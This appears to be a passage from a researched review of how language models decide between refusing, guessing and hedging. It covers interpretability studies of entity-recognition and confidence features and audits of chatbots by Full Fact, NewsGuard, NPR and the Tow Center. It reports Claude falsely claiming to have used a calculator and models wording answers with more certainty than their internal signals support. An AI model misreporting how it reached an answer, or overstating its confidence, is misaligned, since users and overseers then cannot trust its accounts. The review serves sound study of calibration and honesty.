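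As a model reads a question, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. A feature is a direction in those numbers, a particular combination that grows stronger when the text has some property, such as naming a famous athlete. Researchers can find features by subtracting the average numbers for one set of questions from the average for another. They can also train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the numbers as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection. They name each pattern after the text that activates it, so a label like "unknown name" is their interpretation.

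A feature can accompany refusals without causing them. To test whether it causes them, researchers strengthen or suppress the feature while the model is running and see whether the response changes. The probes described earlier only read a model's activity, so they can't establish causation on their own.

### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features inside the models were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones, whatever the type of entity. For example, one was active for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another for the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

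The researchers then asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it normally refused. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model refused almost all of them. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

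The added signals were about twice as large as the model's normal activity in those layers, so adding them shows that the feature can cause refusals, but the removal experiment is better evidence that it normally does. The features came from the base model, so chat training probably connected an existing signal to refusing.

### A default refusal in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this behaviour in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a stand-in for the model out of 30 million features, used it to identify which features influenced a response, and changed those features in the original model to test the result.

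When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologises and says it can't find a sports figure of that name. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, so refusing seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the group, and Claude answers "basketball".

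| Question | Usual response | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Refusal | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Strengthen "unknown name" | No refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Refusal | Strengthen "known answer" | Invents an answer |
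| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Wrong answer | Strongly suppress "known answer" | Eventually refuses |

Claude credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude recognised the name, which suppressed the refusal, but couldn't recall a title and so produced a plausible one. Similarly, a model might recognise Mohammed Racim as a painter and then guess his birthday.

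This explanation of wrong answers rests mainly on one example, and the changes did not produce a refusal in the Jordan case, which shows that the circuit is incomplete. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common the mechanisms are.

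### Recognition without refusal

A model can distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones and still almost never refuse. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Simple measures of how concentrated a model's internal activity was, taken before it began its answer, separated famous names from invented ones with AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00 at every size.

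The smallest model gave consistently correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest about only 19. Two thirds of the questions concerned obscure or invented people, yet the 2,520 answers about athletes included only two refusals and one hedged non-answer. The study shows that a recognisable difference inside a model needn't affect its answers. It doesn't test the circuit in Claude, because Brzezinka didn't change the models' activity.

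Models from different developers also differ in this respect. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that models generally answered "unknown" more often for less recognised names, but one cluster never refused and always produced a confident biography.

The signal to refuse may not be specific to missing knowledge either. Son and colleagues used their matched requests to measure how a model's activity shifted between a request it refused and a similar one it answered. The shifts for knowledge refusals and policy refusals pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they agreed most (1 would mean the same direction). The two kinds of refusal diverged mainly in later layers. A classifier trained on policy refusals was right 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge refusals and their answerable counterparts, but one trained on knowledge refusals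 was right only 58% to 63% of the time on policy refusals and their counterparts. The researchers kept only requests that all six of their models handled as intended, so ambiguous refusals may look different inside the models.

### Other explanations for wrong answers

In questions about scientists, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous than the right one. For one GPT setting, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% otherwise. The study attributes wrong answers to learned links between particular people and attributes such as awards or institutions, rather than to fame alone.

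A model may state that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the role of such links by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name (here, Obama) to the answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, they classed the error as "associated".

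In Llama 3 8B, associated errors looked much like correct recall. Standard detection methods separated them from correct answers with AUCs of 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. Training the model to refuse worked on 33% of associated errors and 82% of the others. Associated errors made up about one in six errors overall and nearly three in ten for the most popular subjects. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) similarly found that strong misleading correlations in training made models refuse fewer questions about unknown people.

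The kind of fact requested matters even when the subject is invented. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 200 prompts about invented subjects for each of 15 kinds of fact. A single linear formula converts a model's representation of the subject into its representation of the answer fairly well for some kinds of fact, such as the country a landmark is in, and less well for others, such as a company's chief executive.

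The better the formula worked, the more often the models guessed instead of refusing, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. Perhaps the formula makes it easy for the model to produce a plausible country even for a landmark that doesn't exist. Lu and colleagues didn't test this by intervening, so the cause could be something else that differs between the kinds of fact.

A refusal may also depend on the model's confidence in a particular answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice ones. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, and the prompt warned that some questions might have no right option, it abstained on 56.6% of questions, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence, measured beforehand, predicted abstention much better than question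 difficulty did. But abstaining lost about 34 right answers per 100 questions and avoided only about 23 wrong ones, so using confidence didn't make the model good at choosing when to abstain.

Kumaran and colleagues then changed a confidence feature in Gemma 3 27B. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence one. Right answers rose from about 20 to about 50 per 100 questions, and wrong answers from about 14 to about 43. This is strong evidence that the feature affects abstention. However, they found the feature by comparing questions where the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with questions where it did so only weakly, so the feature may partly represent the inclination to abstain. Recognising a name could still be one source of the model's confidence.

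### Related but insufficient information

If partial knowledge suppresses refusals, giving a model a relevant but incomplete clue should make it guess more. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about drugs and diseases that included the option "Not enough information to tell". They sorted the questions by whether reference text about the drug names the exact disease, only a broader category, or neither. With lovastatin, for example, the exact disease is familial hyperlipidemia and the broader category is hyperlipidemia.

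The next table gives results for 481 closed-book questions, asked without giving the models any of this text. Each cell shows the percentages of correct, wrong and declined responses, in that order.

| Model | Text names the disease | Text names only its category | Text names neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4 / 17.9 / 21.7 | 35.3 / 32.6 / 32.1 | 25.0 / 15.6 / 59.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 65.1 / 31.1 / 3.8 | 36.7 / 56.7 / 6.5 | 37.5 / 51.2 / 11.2 |
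| Granite 3.1 8B | 50.9 / 24.5 / 24.5 | 33.0 / 33.0 / 34.0 | 26.2 / 26.2 / 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 39.6 / 56.6 / 3.8 | 30.2 / 69.8 / 0.0 | 28.7 / 68.8 / 2.5 |

All four models declined less often and gave more wrong answers in the middle column than in the last, though the difference in wrong answers was tiny for the smallest model. This fits the idea that partial knowledge encourages guessing. But the columns contain different facts, and the researchers treat the closed-book gap as a difference between the questions, which they need to correct for.

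A cleaner test kept the questions the same and changed only the text. For 130 questions, the researchers took a page that named the disease and either replaced the name with the disease's category or deleted every sentence that mentioned it. Averaged over the three larger models, declines were 17.4 points lower with the category than with the deletion, while wrong answers were 5.1 points higher and right answers 12.3 points higher. On 255 questions about which species eat, parasitise or pollinate one another, a similar edit lowered declines by 27.7 points and raised wrong answers by 6.7.

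The clue can also make a wrong answer look well supported. One page described moxifloxacin as a treatment for pneumonia, and the gold answer was *Klebsiella* pneumonia. All five models in the study answered with some type of bacterial pneumonia instead of declining, with confidence of up to 100%. These results fit the recognition account, but Rayeed and colleagues didn't look inside the models, so they didn't show that the same features are responsible.

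### Mistaken and misreported confidence

A wrong answer's implications for honesty depend on what the model represents internally. In the Karpathy example, the features for a known answer were active when they shouldn't have been. Claude's confident wording matched that signal, so the evidence points to a mistake about its own knowledge. The same applies to Cheang and colleagues' associated errors, which internally resemble correct recall.

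Misreporting would mean that a model represents doubt but still gives an unqualified answer. The closest evidence is from Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They found a direction that controls how much doubt a model's wording expresses, and compared this doubt with how much the meaning of its answers varied over repeated samples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA. Many wrong answers were worded confidently even though they varied widely between samples.

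The researchers then adjusted the direction for each question so that the wording better matched the variation. The table shows percentages averaged over three sets of questions.

| Model | Correct: before, after | Refused: before, after | Wrong: before, after | Wrong and confident, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.5, 46.4 | 19.1, 27.9 | 32.4, 25.7 | 22.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.3, 43.4 | 7.8, 21.2 | 46.9, 35.4 | 29.1 |

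Both models lost about two right answers per 100 questions, while Llama avoided about seven wrong ones and Mistral nearly twelve. The models had therefore been expressing more certainty than their own answers supported, which is dishonest in the narrow sense used earlier. But Ji and colleagues measured uncertainty mainly by sampling many answers, and a model writing a single answer may not have all of that information. A probe that estimated the variation among answers from the question alone was less useful for detecting errors.

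Other signs of internal doubt are harder to interpret. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma model that responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information. This feature was typically more active before a wrong answer, with an AUC of 0.73. The Polish models' activity also distinguished invented athletes from famous ones. Researchers can read the signal in both cases, but neither result shows that the model uses it as doubt about its answer.

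Lindsey and colleagues' study also includes a clearer misreport. Claude had to work out the cosine of 23,423 and claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. Tracing showed no sign of a real calculation, though it could have missed one. The false claim was about how Claude got its answer, so the example doesn't show how often models' answers conceal uncertainty about facts.

Misreporting doubt is also different from lying about a known fact. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) studies lying by instructing models to mislead or to sell a product by any means. None of the experiments described here on plain factual questions shows that a model intended to deceive.

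### Responses with several candidates

Researchers have hardly studied multiple-answer responses using measurements inside models. Kumaran and colleagues accepted only a single number as a response, and Lu and colleagues made their grader choose between a refusal and a wrong answer. Suresh and colleagues flagged mixed responses in their work on images, but a response could be flagged without giving more than one candidate answer.

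It is therefore unknown whether the answer "either June 24, 1896 or July 4, 1897" comes from a partly suppressed refusal, two equally strong candidates, or a learned habit of offering options. Gradually strengthening the "known answer" features could help distinguish these explanations. If the model listed several answers at strengths between those that produce refusals and those that produce single answers, partial suppression would be the more likely explanation.

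## What audits of deployed chatbots find

Most people use language models through products such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which combine a model with hidden instructions, filters and usually a search engine. An audit tests the product from the outside, so it measures what users see but can rarely show what causes it.

Audits differ from closed-book benchmarks in other ways too. Most of the questions concern current events, so the right answer may be only a day old and may soon change. The company can replace the model without announcing it, so nobody can repeat an audit exactly. The graders are usually journalists or fact checkers, who have to compare several paragraphs with a published fact check rather than check a single date.

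Many audit questions also contain a false premise. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots were asked why Ukraine bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Auditors call a response that rejects the false premise a debunk. A debunk counts here as a correct answer, not a refusal, because it tells the user what is true.

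### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published that autumn, gives the first results, which cover 22 questions ranging from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff annotated the responses by hand. The models were probably Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, because TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* named those five that October when covering a report with similar findings.

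The annotators scored each response on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Because every response is scored on all five criteria, they map poorly onto the three kinds of failure. A wrong answer scores badly on factuality, or on timeliness if it was once true. "I don't know" might score well on transparency, which includes admitting limitations, but the scores don't show how many responses were refusals or listed several candidate answers.

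Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. In the most consequential errors, models presented outdated rules or figures as current, sometimes on matters that affect people's rights or benefits. Several models also gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. The right response is a list, as it is for the two 100-metre races of 2016, because a single rule misinforms everyone to whom a different one applies.

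Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases", although the report's title suggests that answers often flipped from one day to the next. In one case, a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Asking the same question every day resembles repeated sampling, but a different answer may reflect fresh search results, an updated model or a change in the facts, as well as chance.

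The title also mentions a "confidence problem". The evidence for it is stale information stated as fact, missing caveats and uneven attribution to sources. This evidence shows failures to signal doubt, but it doesn't measure calibration.

An earlier trial by Full Fact focused on false claims that were spreading online. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing the fact check. In five months they found 39 major errors. For instance, three models treated a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real. Several models made some of the same errors, so counting each model separately gives 67 wrong answers. Full Fact doesn't report how many answers were right or how many were refusals, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

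The reporters repeated their questions after publication. Every model that had been wrong about the plane window now answered correctly, but two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as authentic. Grok's new answer retracted a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but also stated that Mamdani was not the mayor.

OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact had tested the models through the companies' programming interfaces for software developers, which OpenAI said was not the typical ChatGPT experience. OpenAI also said that some prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the images or videos themselves. Google called the Gemini models out of date and reported that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. The retest is weak evidence because Full Fact's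 corrections were online by then. The complaint about old models is stronger for Gemini 2.5 than for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made several of the errors and was part of what Full Fact described as Google's newest generation.

### NewsGuard's false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, has audited leading chatbots since 2024. It usually tests each chatbot on ten false claims from the news, using three kinds of prompt for each claim. These are a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). Graders then record whether the chatbot repeated the claim, debunked it or gave no substantive response.

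NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to 0% in August 2025, while repetitions of false claims rose from 18% to 35%. The table adds results from other rounds, all in percentages. Debunks for the two Augusts are calculated by subtracting non-responses and repetitions from 100%. The June 2024 round used only Russian disinformation.

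| Round | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Debunked | Wrong share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 32 | 25 | 43 | 56 |
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 | 37 |
| June 2025 | 28 | 12 | 60 | 71 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 100 |

NewsGuard's headline leaves out the rise in debunks between the two Augusts, from 51% to 65%. Non-responses fell by 31 points, while false claims rose by 17 and debunks by 14. Whether the chatbots got worse therefore depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If each debunk earns one point and each false claim loses one, their score per 100 prompts fell from 33 to 30. If each false claim loses only half a point, it rose from 42 to 47.5.

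The doubling also depends heavily on which months one compares. Every round uses new claims, and some are harder to debunk than others. Between July and August 2025 the share of false responses rose by 15 percentage points, almost as much as over the whole year. The evidence that non-responses disappeared is stronger, because their rate fell in each of the three rounds of summer 2025 and was already far below its level a year earlier.

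Results for individual chatbots are even less reliable, because each one gives only about 30 responses per round. The Decoder reported that in August 2025 Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and Gemini 16.67%, which works out to three and five responses. NewsGuard normally published only totals for the whole group, but it published individual results in this anniversary edition, explaining that a year of audits had produced enough data to compare companies (NewsGuard, 2025).

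More recent figures don't show a continued rise. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the share of false claims across 11 chatbots at just over 28% in January 2026, about the same as in June 2025. In August 2026 Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time in another NewsGuard test. The two percentages are not comparable, because "failed to debunk" would include refusals as well as repeated falsehoods.

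### Where NewsGuard's categories don't fit

A repeated claim is usually a wrong answer, and a non-response is usually a refusal. But NewsGuard's non-responses include both ordinary refusals, in which a chatbot cites the date when its training data ended, and policy refusals, in which it won't discuss a sensitive subject. The fall in non-responses from 31% to 0% could therefore mean that the chatbots gained access to recent news, that their developers relaxed the rules on politics, or both.

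Malicious prompts fit even less well, because someone who asks for an article promoting a false claim doesn't want a factual answer. The chatbot may write the article even though its model assigns the claim a low probability. A third of the prompts are malicious, so a chatbot that answered every honest question correctly but obeyed every malicious request would have a false-claim rate of 33%. Declining to write the article would also count as a failure under the 2025 rules, although many people would want the chatbot to decline.

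NewsGuard's treatment of refusals has also changed. In its June 2024 audit, NewsGuard gave responses that avoided the subject the same favourable grade as debunks, "No Misinformation", according to material from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Responses that gave the false claim with a disclaimer got a separate grade, "Repeats with Caution". The Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* lists 152 false responses without a disclaimer, 29 with one, 144 refusals and 245 debunks.

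By 2025 NewsGuard was adding non-responses to false claims to get a "fail rate", as in its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). Counting the 144 refusals this way would have raised the June 2024 failure rate from 32% to 57%. Neither rule is wrong, but a chatbot that began guessing instead of refusing would look worse if only false claims counted as failures and might look better if refusals counted too.

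No grade covers multiple-answer responses. If a chatbot gave both the true and the false account of an event without choosing between them, the grader would have to decide whether it had repeated the false claim.

In July 2026, NPR, working with NewsGuard, tested the six most popular chatbots in the United States on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Each chatbot was asked a neutral and a leading question about each narrative, 30 questions in all. Reviewers checked whether the response opened with a direct and accurate answer, whether its body correctly analysed the premise or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. They classed a response that met all three criteria as a debunk, one that met none as a complete failure, and any other as "muddled". The chatbots debunked about three quarters of the narratives.

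Under NPR's scheme, a response that sets out two accounts and leaves the matter open would probably count as muddled, because its analysis may be sound although it reaches no conclusion. A response that repeats a falsehood and corrects it further down would probably also count as muddled. A plain "I don't know" has no accurate opening, analysis or conclusion, so it would count as a complete failure, the same as a confident falsehood. NPR's scheme is therefore better than NewsGuard's at recording indecision but worse at recording refusals.

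Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. The first objection is a disagreement about grading. NPR counted muddled responses as failures, but when it compared chatbots with search engines, it looked only at responses that did not challenge the falsehood at all. The second objection is fair with regard to everyday error rates, because the test used only known falsehoods.

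### What a search engine changes

A model without search has to refuse or guess when asked about something that happened after its training. Search removes that reason for refusing, and NewsGuard blames it for the change in its audit results, in which the chatbots stopped declining to answer but treated unreliable websites as credible. This explanation is plausible, but the audit can't isolate the effect of search because developers also released new models and revised their rules during the year.

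Perplexity doesn't fit the explanation well, because it was built around web search from the start. According to The Decoder, it debunked every claim in August 2024. A year later it repeated almost half of them. Adding search can't explain that decline, but it might be due to a growing supply of false articles for Perplexity to find.

Other evidence supports the idea that source quality matters. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate information where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In Full Fact's trial, several models corrected themselves by citing Full Fact's own fact checks, which shows that search helps when a good source exists.

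Search can reduce refusals without helping a model judge when it should refuse. If the only available articles on a claim come from one network of propaganda sites, the honest response is that no reliable source confirms it. ChatGPT came close to this when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. It replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data.

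Products can also decline to answer without telling the user. The AI summaries above search results did worse than chatbots in NPR's test, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the narratives most of the time. But Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that had failed, those queries no longer produced summaries. This turned wrong answers into something like refusals, but users can't tell that the system withheld a response. A later audit of the same questions would also find fewer errors.

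### The Tow Center's test of AI search

For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools. The tools had to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results, so search should have been enough for the task.

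They graded the 1,600 responses on the article, the publisher and the web address. They labeled each response correct, correct but incomplete, partially incorrect, completely incorrect or "not provided". A sixth label, "crawler blocked", marked publishers that forbid the company's software to read their sites.

The eight tools answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Seven of the eight were more likely to give a wrong answer than to state a limitation. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, never declined to answer, and expressed doubt in only 15 responses, so at least 119 of its wrong answers carried no warning. In the Tow Center's earlier test of ChatGPT, CJR counted 153 partly or entirely wrong responses out of 200, and only seven that stated any difficulty in answering.

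Microsoft's Copilot was the exception. It declined more questions than it answered, even though it could search the web and none of the publishers blocked its crawler. A high refusal rate therefore does not necessarily mean that a chatbot lacks access to the information.

The paid tools, Perplexity Pro at $20 a month and Grok 3 at $40, gave more correct answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, while the free versions declined more often. On closed-book questions, larger models similarly refused less often than smaller ones and gave more right and wrong answers. With only two pairs, the test can't separate the effect of paying from other differences between the products, such as Grok 3 being a newer model than the free Grok 2.

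"Not provided" corresponds most closely to a refusal, but it again includes policy refusals. Gemini declined some excerpts because they seemed to concern politics, saying it couldn't help with elections and political figures. *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks* (Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen, 2024) reports the same pattern before the 2024 British election. In 300 responses to 100 election questions, Gemini often declined, while ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity usually answered directly.

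A benchmark would grade some of these wrong answers differently. A response that names the right article but links to a dead page is labelled "partially incorrect", even though it answers the question of which newspaper ran the story. This may affect many of Grok 3's results, since 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages. The definition of "completely incorrect" also allows for missing details, which makes it harder to distinguish from "not provided". "Crawler blocked" describes the publisher's settings rather than the response, and no label covers a response that offers two possible articles.

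The researchers acknowledge that few people use chatbots this way, and that they ran each query only once, so another run would probably give different outputs. Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied, and neither addressed the specific findings. OpenAI listed its efforts to improve citations, and Microsoft said that it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers.

### How much the graders decide

Audits that count any mistake in a response produce very different numbers from those that look at the main point. *Introducing NewsBench*, by Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots on news, reports that about 30% of responses from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained at least one verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date or attribution. NPR's reviewers checked only the gist and the central facts.

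By Forum AI's measure, 9% of ChatGPT's responses contained an error, as did 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. Claude had the lowest rate of false claims in NewsGuard's earlier audit, from August 2025. The models had changed between the two audits, but the audits also measured different things. A chatbot can reject every hoax and still get small details wrong in long, informative answers. Many of those answers might be graded correct under the rules of SimpleQA Verified, which don't count errors outside the direct answer.

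Failure rates rise further when an audit combines several criteria. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) quotes Forum AI's finding that 90% of answers about elections failed "on accuracy, bias, or source selection". About 36% of the answers contained a factual error, so most of the failures concerned only bias or the choice of sources.

Forum AI replaced most of the human grading with language models that it had adjusted to match experts. It could therefore grade answers to more than 3,100 questions, but the models may repeat the same misjudgement throughout. Human grading is hard to do at that scale. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* describes a BBC test in which 45 journalists judged the responses to just 100 questions on seven criteria.

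### How people react to expressed doubt

Auditors can record that an answer contains a caveat, but not whether readers notice it. In NPR's test, Meta AI repeated a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Wack thought the caveat was better than nothing but doubted that it excused the paragraphs before it.

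In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of whom saw responses from a fictional AI search engine. When those responses expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The improvement seemed to come from accepting fewer wrong answers, though participants still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

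*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, the study in which readers overestimated models' accuracy, also found that longer explanations made readers more confident in answers that were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long, fluent answer with one doubtful sentence at the end probably conveys more confidence than the model has.

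These experiments tested hedged answers, so they can't show how people respond to a refusal. A person who reads "I don't know" may drop the question, search elsewhere or try a chatbot that never refuses, and how much harm a refusal prevents depends on what people usually do next.
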